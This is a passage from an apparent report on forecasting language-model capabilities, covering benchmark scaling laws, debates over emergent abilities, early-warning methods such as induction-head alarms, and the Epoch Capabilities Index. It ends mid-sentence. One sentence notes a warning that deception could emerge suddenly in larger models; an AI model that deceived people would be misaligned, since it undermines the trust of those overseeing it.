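Inverse scaling can have ordinary causes. For example, a larger model has memorized more famous phrases, so it may do worse when someone asks it to end a familiar proverb with a different word.

The choice of validation text also matters. Gadre's team trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a more varied collection. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, the two groups follow the same curve if researchers measure loss on C4. If researchers measure loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appear much better. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage in the form of a conversation, the RedPajama models look better when loss is measured on C4, and the C4 models look better when it is measured on code.

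A likely reason is that RedPajama contains a lot of code and C4 contains little. A model trained on C4 has to be stronger overall to reach the same loss on code, so comparing the two groups at equal code loss favors the C4 models. A forecaster who predicts that models will gain an ability at a certain loss therefore has to specify the text used to measure the loss and the data used to train the model.

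Even with the same validation text, the details of an experiment can change the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with a second project's on ten tasks that both had used, and three scaled differently. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, had a nonmonotonic trend in Gadre's experiments and a clean one in the second project, where the questions had more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in the second project because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39% figure therefore describes one set of experiments, and another set might have given a different share.

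### Apple's direct law

In December 2025, Krajewski and colleagues, working at Apple, reported much better results with the direct route. They carried out 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens of text, and tested the models on twelve benchmarks. For each benchmark they fitted the law

−log Q = A/C^a

Q is the score as a fraction, C is the training compute, and A and a are constants for that benchmark. The logarithm is natural.

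Suppose the exponent a is 0.2 and a model scores 30%. The negative logarithm of 0.30 is 1.204. Ten times the compute divides this by 10^0.2, or 1.585, which gives 0.760. The predicted score is e^−0.760, or about 47%. Two further tenfold increases would raise it to 62% and then 74%. A model with a tenth of the original compute would score 15%, and one with a hundredth would score 5%. The law produces an S-curve, and multiplying compute raises the score most when it is around 37%. An exponent of 0.2 is realistic, since the fitted coefficients seem to imply values between about 0.13 and 0.37. However, the published table appears to mislabel its columns.

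On multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first subtract the score a model would get by guessing and rescale the rest to run from 0 to 1. On a test with four options, a score of 30% is 5 points above chance, or 0.067 on the new scale. With the same exponent, this adjustment lowers the forecast for ten times the compute from 47% to about 39%.

To test the law, the team fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points. It was 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) and 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Two versions of the two-step method had errors about three times those of the direct law.

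A *broken scaling law*, which Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed in 2023, did nearly as well. It joins several power laws into a smooth curve whose slope changes at each break. With one break, its average error was 2.5 points. Each formula beat the other on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the results are weak evidence that the simpler one describes how models really improve. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fits another S-shaped formula to several of the same benchmarks. The formula applies a power law to the logarithm of the ratio between the score's distance above guessing and its distance below 100%.

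All these curves need an upper limit. Krajewski and colleagues normally set it at a perfect score, although some benchmarks contain wrong or ambiguous answers that make a perfect score unrealistic. When they fitted the limit to the data instead, the error on HellaSwag fell from 3.0 points to 0.8. But for WebQS, a set of factual questions, the fitted limit was 51%, which they consider unlikely to be correct. Their models scored too far below the limit on that test to show where it was. This is a serious problem for predicting from early results how far an ability will eventually improve.

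### Why both results can be right

The two studies tested different things, which is why their findings can seem contradictory. Krajewski and colleagues kept the mixture of training data fixed within each fit. When they trained a second group of models on C4 alone, the law still worked on eight general tasks, but scores on code and mathematics dropped to chance. Each mixture needs its own constants. Lourie, Hu and Cho studied what happens when researchers change the data, the validation text or the setup, as developers constantly do.

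The tasks also differed. Apple's twelve benchmarks are popular general tests. The 46 tasks also include established tests, but some come from BIG-Bench, a large collection with many unusual tasks. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that mixed tasks of this kind can show sudden steps or reversals.

They also fitted their law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance (with a lower cutoff for one hard programming benchmark). This is reasonable because scores near chance are mostly noise, but it removes the flat early part of the curve, where a breakthrough task looks the same as one that no model will ever solve. They found that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. The law can therefore be used to forecast how an ability will grow once models have begun to show it, but not when it will first appear.

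The forecasts also extrapolated over only a small range of compute. Suppose a model scores 5% and a forecaster isn't sure whether the exponent is 0.20 or 0.25. The predicted scores are 13% and 16% with 6.7 times the compute, but 47% and 59% with a thousand times the compute. A method that was off by 2 points in Apple's test could therefore be off by much more over the range that OpenAI covered with GPT-4.

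### What the 2026 studies add

One response to irregular tasks is to predict scores with a neural network instead of a formula. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small network on 144 public training runs. It takes a model's scores from the first fifth of a run, along with the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-curves that predict score from loss, even though the team gave the S-curves the true loss at every later point.

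The usual formulas did especially badly on model families outside the fitted data, where their errors were around four times as large. The neural network also identified the better of two competing runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-curves. About 90% of its advantage came from dropping the fixed formula and using the scores observed so far. Giving the network the average loss as well brought no further improvement.

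The network makes better predictions than the S-curves do, but only once a training run has begun, because it needs data from the start of the run. The team tested it only on classification tasks, in which a model chooses among given answers, and not on tasks such as writing a program.

Patel and colleagues tried to get information from tasks that models can't yet do. Small models may all score close to zero on a very hard test, which leaves no trend to extend. The researchers instead gave each model an expert solution, written by a person or a stronger model, and measured how well it predicted each next token. A model that can't find a crucial step may still assign it a high probability when it appears in the solution. Combinations of such measures ranked the 18 reasoning models with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. In a separate experiment, the combinations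 roughly halved the error in forecasting scores over an 18-fold range of compute. This looks like a more promising early signal than a better curve through the scores, because it can detect progress before the scores change.

Poor experiments may also explain some of the irregularity. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied models with as few as 4 million parameters, a size earlier researchers had considered too small for reliable scaling laws. They varied the hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. They found no usable scaling law for loss when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. Small models are very sensitive to these settings, so a researcher who tries only a few combinations may mistake bad tuning for a failure of scaling.

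Long-range forecasts were unreliable even with careful tuning. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the scaling law to separate samples of 128 runs each, the curves agreed near the data but gave very different values for the lowest possible loss. They recommend using small experiments to choose between model designs. For this purpose, they treat loss as a good stand-in for ability, provided that the training data stay the same. They don't think small experiments can yet predict the effects of changing the data.

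Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, study models that developers have trained further after pretraining. For a given amount of pretraining compute, they estimate a score boundary that 98% of these models should not exceed, rather than predicting one model's score. They used about 7,000 models and six benchmarks, fitted each boundary to models from one period, and checked it against models from the next. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models within the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

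The main exception was MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, where the boundary kept rising. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary rose from 3% to 94% over the course of the data. On MMLU-Pro, a test of professional knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%, so model size limited scores on the knowledge test much more than on the mathematics test.

### Unwritten tests and new kinds of training

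Every law in this section depends on a test that already exists. Apple's formula needs values of A and a for each benchmark, and researchers can estimate them only from models that have taken it. Patel and colleagues can work with tasks that models fail, but someone still has to write the tasks and obtain solutions. Hu and colleagues' neural network did well on 13 tasks left out of its training, but these came from the same collection of 66 as the training tasks. Much of what people want to know about AGI concerns work that nobody has turned into a test. A forecast of HumanEval scores doesn't predict how well a model would run a laboratory or handle a dispute between two customers, and nobody knows how to weight existing benchmarks to predict this.

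Later training also makes scores harder to predict. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law to models straight after pretraining, and they warn that subsequent training can change the scores. Zhang and colleagues found that the size of this change depends on the task. Models fresh from pretraining were already close to the boundary for finished models on knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro, but well below it on mathematics and on following instructions. The boundary also moved most on mathematics, so a forecaster in 2024 who had fitted these curves perfectly would still have underestimated what models of the same size could soon do.

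## Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

Forecasts of test scores work only once models do better than guessing. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities they called emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them and larger models have them, so nobody could have predicted them by extending the smaller models' scores. As training compute grew, scores stayed at the level of guessing, sometimes through several tenfold increases, and then rose steeply.

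Many reported cases of sudden improvement used few-shot prompting, in which a tester puts a few solved examples before a question and the model continues the pattern without further training. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 training operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

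The Word in Context test, which measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows why this is a problem for early warning. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be to blame, and proposed trying a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and about eight times the compute. Shortly before the ability appeared, the flat scores had suggested that scaling would not produce it. Wei and colleagues also listed dozens of tasks on which every model still scored at chance, and which they thought future models might suddenly become able to do.

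"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) warned that risks such as deception could also emerge suddenly as models grow. If the abilities that today's models lack arrive this way too, benchmark scores will not show in advance that AGI is approaching.

However, the size at which an ability appears varies between models. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

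### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer takes 20 steps and earns credit only if every step is right. If a model independently gets each step right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^20.

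| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

As accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, the model's score rises by 70 points. The number of wrong steps falls steadily down the table, but someone who looked only at the last column would think the ability had appeared suddenly.

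A model's probability of getting one token right is e^(−loss), so its probability of getting L tokens right is about e^(−L × loss). If loss falls as a power law, this formula has the same form as Apple's direct law for benchmark scores, and a longer answer only increases A, the constant that multiplies the power law. On this view, an emergent ability follows an ordinary scaling curve whose early part is too close to zero to see.

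On a multiple-choice question with two options, a model that raises its probability for the right answer from 49% to 51% goes from no credit to full credit. Small test sets also make gains look more sudden, because a model that solves one problem in a thousand will probably score zero on a test of a hundred questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from strict scoring and too few test problems. They gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition to four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps became smooth curves. Even the smallest model beat chance when they still scored whole answers but generated many more problems. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That count is weak evidence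 by itself, because widely used rules will produce more claims of every kind. As a better test, they rescored existing answers from Google's LaMDA models with a continuous measure, and the jumps disappeared.

Schaeffer went too far in telling Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that people could "perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed", referring to the fear that large models will have unpredictable abilities. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The height of the jump grows smoothly with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks are like the hurdle, especially those that need a long chain of reasoning in which one mistake ruins the result. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey,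 asks whether an ability that looks sudden under one score and gradual under another should still count as emergent. For someone who wants to know when AI could do a 20-step job unsupervised, the relevant score is the strict one, which requires every step to be right.

The metric argument helps a forecaster who knows what the steps are. If a model's accuracy per step were 80% and rising, the forecaster would have warning even while the model finished only 1% of the jobs. But Barak points out that people often can't divide a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until they have solved it. Wei and colleagues had already run into a similar difficulty on six emergent tasks. Small models' loss on the correct answers was falling while their official scores stayed flat, but the researchers couldn't use this to predict when the scores would rise.

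### Thresholds in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that some jumps remained even with a continuous score, so scoring can't be the whole explanation. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved copies at regular intervals, and tested the copies on twelve datasets. On eight of these, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K mathematics problems, all three models stayed at chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2. Their scores then rose gradually, so the surprising part was when they started to improve.

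For the two exams, the team replaced accuracy with the probability that the model assigned to the right option, and the threshold remained. They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. This score began to fall before the threshold, but it can fall without the model learning anything about the subject. A model that assigns 100% probability to one of four options at random averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Du and colleagues' models did no better than 0.75 until they reached the threshold. The LaMDA test also used the Brier score, so some of the smooth improvement there might have the same cause.

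*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that MMLU and CommonsenseQA scores stayed flat and then rose under a continuous measure.

Du and colleagues therefore propose defining an emergent ability by loss instead of size, as an ability that is absent in models with higher loss but present in models with lower loss. This definition accounts for cases such as LLaMA-13B, which beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better text. Like other loss figures, the threshold of 2.2 can't be applied to another developer's models, and Du and colleagues found it only after their own models had crossed it. They also say that larger models may not have further thresholds. Their results make it more plausible that OpenAI's models will gain new abilities at a particular loss, as Pachocki expects, but don't provide a way to predict what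 the loss or the abilities will be.

### Runs that differ only by chance

Developers usually train one model at each size, so a chart of scores against size can't separate the effect of size from luck. To measure this luck, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models that differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes a model's starting values and the order of its training data (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2026, first released in 2025). For one task, adding long numbers, they trained the models on examples of up to length 35 and tested them at length 40, with 200 seeds at each model size.

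At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, one of models that could add the longer numbers and one of models that mostly couldn't. The clusters remained when the team replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. Single-layer models never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were. Successful runs first appeared abruptly at three layers, and their share then grew gradually with size.

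A gradual rise in the share of training runs that succeed can look like a sudden jump in ability when a developer trains only one model at each size. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 5%, and the share of successful runs at five model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises steadily from 13.5% to 81.5%. But a developer who trains one model at each size might see scores of 5%, 5%, 5%, 90% and 90%, and conclude that the ability requires the fourth size. Another developer using the same method might see the jump at the second size.

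Zhao and colleagues then tried to reproduce this in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. Training it from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values and trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture.

- With 5% MMLU questions, most of the 80 models scored near zero. That is worse than guessing, because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format at all.
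- With 10%, the models split into two clusters, one near zero and one at 25% (the level of guessing) or above.
- With more than 20%, all 80 models scored around or above 25%.

The clusters at 10% also appeared in the models' loss on the MMLU questions, and a statistical test put the probability that a single cluster would look this divided below 0.1%. Loss on the training text showed only one smooth cluster, so a developer could not have predicted from the usual loss curve which kind of model would result.

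Zhao and colleagues conclude that the probability of learning an ability changes smoothly with model size, while individual runs jump. This contradicts the simple form of both earlier positions. The jumps are real, since they still appear under continuous scoring, but the model size at which a run jumps depends partly on chance. Averages can also mislead, as on a counting task where average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. Some of the nonmonotonic trends that Lourie, Hu and Cho found on other tasks might have a similar explanation.

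The Qwen experiment is more limited than the one on addition. The sudden improvement was mostly in answering in the right format, not in knowledge of subjects such as law or chemistry. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored at or above guessing in every run with 10% MMLU questions, but it went through its training data five times and the smaller model only twice, so size may not be the only reason for the difference. Nobody has trained a frontier model 80 times to see whether its abilities vary in the same way.

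### Anticipating an ability

Continuous scores are the easiest way to look for an ability before it appears. The evidence that they help comes from GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, but it is limited to simple arithmetic, where the correct digits are easy to define.

Repeated attempts help measure rare successes when a test has no finer score than pass or fail. If a model fails a problem 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, which matters if users will try the problem a million times. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, estimate such rates by fitting a distribution of difficulty across all the problems in a test and using most of the attempts on the hardest ones. They predicted success rates from 10,000 attempts in total, then checked the predictions with 10,000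 attempts per problem. Their method predicts how an existing model would do with more attempts, not what a larger model could do. But a rise in success rate from 0.01% to 0.1% between two models would be a sign of progress that an ordinary test would miss.

Training with many random seeds can show whether an ability is possible at a given model size. This worked for Zhao's addition models and, with partial resets, for Qwen models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but it is too expensive for the largest models.

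Snell and colleagues tried to predict when an ability will emerge while every available model is still at chance. They used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model begins to beat chance at a higher loss than an ordinary one, and more examples move this point further. They described the scores with

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, and A is how fast the score improves. E is the loss at which the improvement starts. The researchers then fitted a curve to how E changes with the number of fine-tuning examples, and extended it to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt, which involves no fine-tuning.

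The team fitted the curve to saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion. On MMLU, they could predict emergence with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model used. The figure was 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA (a grammar test), and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. If developers' training compute grew fourfold each year, these margins would give six months' to a year's notice.

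These leads depend on a generous standard. Snell and colleagues counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss. By Hoffmann's formula, going from 10^22 to 4.3 × 10^22 operations lowers the loss by about 0.09, so a prediction could count as successful even if its error was as large as the lead itself. Their best predictions, which used all the data from the small model, had errors well below 0.1.

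Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for models larger than any they had. All the LLaMA 2 models, which go up to 70 billion parameters, failed almost every problem in APPS, a hard programming test. The researchers predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test this on. Their method also needs training examples for the task, and they warn that it may work less well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills.

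Another approach is to look inside the model while it trains. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. They depend on a simpler part, which forms first and attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in seed and set an alarm to go off when the simpler part reached a fixed strength. The alarm came a median of 975 training steps before the model learned to copy, or about 15% of the time the model took to learn it. An alarm based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but came only 50 steps ahead.

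Most studies of early warning don't test whether the alarm stays silent when the ability never arrives. Howe built models that couldn't learn to copy, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm gave no false warnings on the first 15. Howe then designed an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, and the alarm went off in all 10 models that couldn't learn to copy. A combined alarm, which also required early signs of copying in the model's behavior, gave no false warnings in these 10 runs or in any of the other 23 where the model couldn't learn to copy. Zero in 33 is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

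The length of the warning is proportional to how long the ability takes to appear. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came after 84% of that time. For an ability that appears on day 60 of a training run, that would be about nine days' notice, enough for a developer to pause but too little for a government to respond. Howe checked that the simpler part also forms first in public models with up to a billion parameters, but says the method isn't established for frontier models. The main obstacle is that researchers don't know what precedes most of the abilities that worry them, as they do for induction heads.

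### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses a definition from the study of complex systems, in which a property is emergent if it allows a new and much shorter description of the system. For example, an engineer can predict the flow of water from bulk properties such as pressure without following each molecule. Under this definition, a sudden rise in scores may also be the wrong thing to look for, because a sudden change is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A computer program may start working only when the programmer adds the last loop, but people wouldn't call the result emergent.

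They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold: a new internal organization that comes with scale, a rapid transition to it, compressed internal representations that the system uses, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and generalization from one task to others. For a language model, an emergent *capability* would combine success at a task with evidence of such internal structure. Benchmark scores measure only success at the task. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites a rival explanation for the scores from Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt.

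Krakauer and colleagues set stricter criteria for emergent *intelligence*, which they define as the internal use of such compressed concepts to solve a broad range of problems, often by analogy. Physicists, for instance, use the inverse square law to understand gravity, electricity and sound. A calculator has many capabilities but can't adapt one of its rules to a new purpose, whereas a mathematician can apply a few ideas to many problems. They summarize capability as "more is different" and intelligence as "less is more", and consider emergent intelligence unproven in language models.

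To show it, researchers would have to find a compact concept inside a model, show that the model relies on it across very different problems, and show that a small change adapts it to a new one. They would also have to rule out memorized examples and shortcuts. The model trained on Othello moves is among the best candidates for the first step, but Krakauer and colleagues note that a later study described its internal board as a large "bag of heuristics". They also consider the evidence weak that the model uses this board to choose moves. They want to see a short verbal explanation reorganize a network as it can reorganize a person's understanding. Language models follow new instructions immediately, but this is again behavioral evidence.

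A huge collection of separate capabilities could satisfy the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, so the distinction between capability and intelligence hardly matters there. Chollet's definition is much closer to what Krakauer and colleagues call intelligence. By their standard, even the Navier–Stokes proof from OpenAI's internal model would be evidence only of capability until someone could show how the model found it.

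## Combining many benchmarks into one capability scale

A single benchmark can track progress for only a short time. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and a new test may at first be too hard to distinguish between models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Developers also stop reporting results on old tests as they adopt new ones, so models released a few years apart may have no test in common.

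### How item response theory joins tests

Schools face the same problem when students sit different exams. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, solves it by placing students and questions on one scale. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, adapted it by treating each AI model as a student and each whole benchmark as a question. The expected score is

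score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's level.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, the level at which a model scores 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as models pass that level.

In an invented example, three models take two tests, and only model B takes both. Each test has a slope of 0.1, and the Easy test has a difficulty of 100.

| Model | Score on Easy | Score on Hard | Estimated level |
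|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | 100 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 120 |
| C | – | 73% | 140 |

Rearranging the formula gives C − D = ln(s/(1 − s))/α, where s is the score. Model A scored 50% on the Easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Model B scored 88%, so its capability is 20 points higher. Model B scored 27% on the Hard test, which puts it 10 points below that test's difficulty of 130. Model C is 10 points above the Hard test, at 140, and therefore 40 points above Model A, although the two never took the same test. By the same formula, Model A would score about 5% on the Hard test, and Model C would score about 98% on the Easy test.

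The link between A and C depends entirely on B. If B had scored 32% on the Hard test instead of 27%, C's level would drop by 2.5 points. The estimates are even more sensitive to scores near the maximum. Going from 98% to 99% on the Easy test would raise a model's level by 7 points, while going from 50% to 51% would raise it by only 0.4.

The slopes and difficulties of real benchmarks are unknown, so a researcher has to estimate them together with the models' levels from many overlapping scores. The researcher also has to fix the scale's zero point and unit size, because the scores don't determine either. For example, doubling every distance and halving every slope would leave all the predicted scores unchanged.

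### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same approach to a dataset that Epoch AI keeps updating, which had 41 benchmarks by mid-2026. The index has no maximum. Epoch AI sets its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

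| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The last two values come from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and the others from Epoch AI's data of 1 September. Anthropic's capability index, which appeared earlier beside the companies' losses, is within two points of the ECI for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5. The agreement is reassuring, although the two indexes may share many benchmarks.

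Between those two sets of values, Epoch AI changed its method. It used to find the single best-fitting set of levels, difficulties and slopes, then refit the formula to resampled data to see how much the answer varied. Álvarez and Barry (2026) describe the new method in *Updating the Epoch Capabilities Index methodology to use a Bayesian model*. It starts from a wide range of possible values and works out how probable each one is, given the scores. A model's ECI is now the average of the resulting distribution for that model. The new method also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

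Bogaart and colleagues report that the change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Its main benefit is that Epoch AI can now estimate how likely one model is to be more capable than another. It gives Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance for Claude Fable 5.1. These estimates rely on the assumption that one number can describe a model's capability.

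The new method can't use a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI enters 99.9% instead. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of substitute affects the results. In the example above, a score of 99.9% would put a model 69 points above a test's difficulty, while 99% would put it only 46 points above. This effect could grow as models get perfect scores on more tests.

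### What one point means

How much one ECI point adds to a test score depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual data, with the ARC-AGI puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. For a model near that level, one more ECI point adds about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

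At the recent rate of 14 points a year, one point represents about 26 days of progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon, though that relationship may not last. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate.

A one-point lead means very little. In the September data, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 all scored between 161 and 162.5, and each had a 90% interval about six points wide. Older models have much wider intervals because they have fewer informative scores. The interval for LLaMA-7B, from 2023, runs from 86 to 103. If Astra and Fable 5.2 have independent errors of about three points either way, the error on the difference between them is about four points. Fable 5.2's five-point lead is therefore probably real, but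 its exact size is uncertain.

These intervals don't account for the choice of benchmarks. When Astra's overall score was 166, two points above Fable 5.1's, Lee broke it down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. An index with more programming tests could have put Fable 5.1 first. Ho and colleagues say their method has a related weakness, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight without adding any questions.

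*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and concluded that their combined scores contain substantial measurement noise. An index can reduce some of this noise by averaging, but not errors that shift many test scores in the same direction, such as those caused by training aimed at benchmarks.

### The faster trend since 2024

Epoch AI fitted one line to record-setting reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and another to record-setting models without that training. The record for reasoning models rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others. An earlier Epoch AI analysis split the data by date instead and found a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards.

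The timing of the speed-up doesn't perfectly match the release of reasoning models. Ho and colleagues also placed the break in April 2024, when the rate of progress rose by a factor of 1.95, but OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September. Scores are noisy enough that the best-fitting date could be off by several months. Something else could also have started the speed-up.

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how well their method detects sudden accelerations in progress. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months if all models sped up. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations in which none had happened. They recommend using it, together with other evidence, to decide when to investigate.

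This makes it hard to interpret Fable 5.2's record. The line for reasoning models, fitted to records up to June 2026, projected a score of about 168 for the week Fable was released, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Fable's score is at the very top of that range. Bogaart and colleagues note that AI systems might be speeding up AI research, but that Fable's score is only one data point. The projection also predates the change of method, so the comparison isn't exact.

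Even a perfectly reliable trend would not give a date for AGI, because both anchors are AI models and no score on the scale marks human level. Steps on the scale are also equal only because the formula defines them that way. Going from 160 to 170 multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor as going from 130 to 140, but it could matter much more or much less to an employer.

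### Scores that rise together

Models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others, as they must be for a single index to work. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same field and 0.68 for pairs in different fields, so a model's rank on a mathematics benchmark predicts its rank on a programming benchmark nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

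Researchers often study this pattern with principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation. If every benchmark measured a separate ability, no component would stand out.

In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto used this analysis to build what they called observational scaling laws. They collected benchmark scores for about 100 public models instead of training new ones, and found that three components accounted for around 97% of the variation. Within each model family, the components rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, though some families gained more from the same compute than others. The researchers then fitted S-curves relating the components to performance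 on harder tasks. From weaker models, they could predict several supposedly emergent abilities and GPT-4's performance as an agent. Their method can compare models from developers who use different training data, which is difficult with forecasts from loss.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined what remains after the main component, using newer and more varied tests. The main component accounted for about half the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark. A second component, which was only borderline significant, was high for models that did well on tasks such as operating a computer but badly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness". The remaining components looked like noise. The analysts had to fill in missing scores from similar models, which may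 have made the data look more orderly than they were.

Differences between companies are easier to see with only two tests. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared the scores of 34 models from ten companies on SWE-bench Verified, which asks them to fix real software problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was 0.72, so coding scores accounted for about half of the variation in science scores. The best-fitting line was

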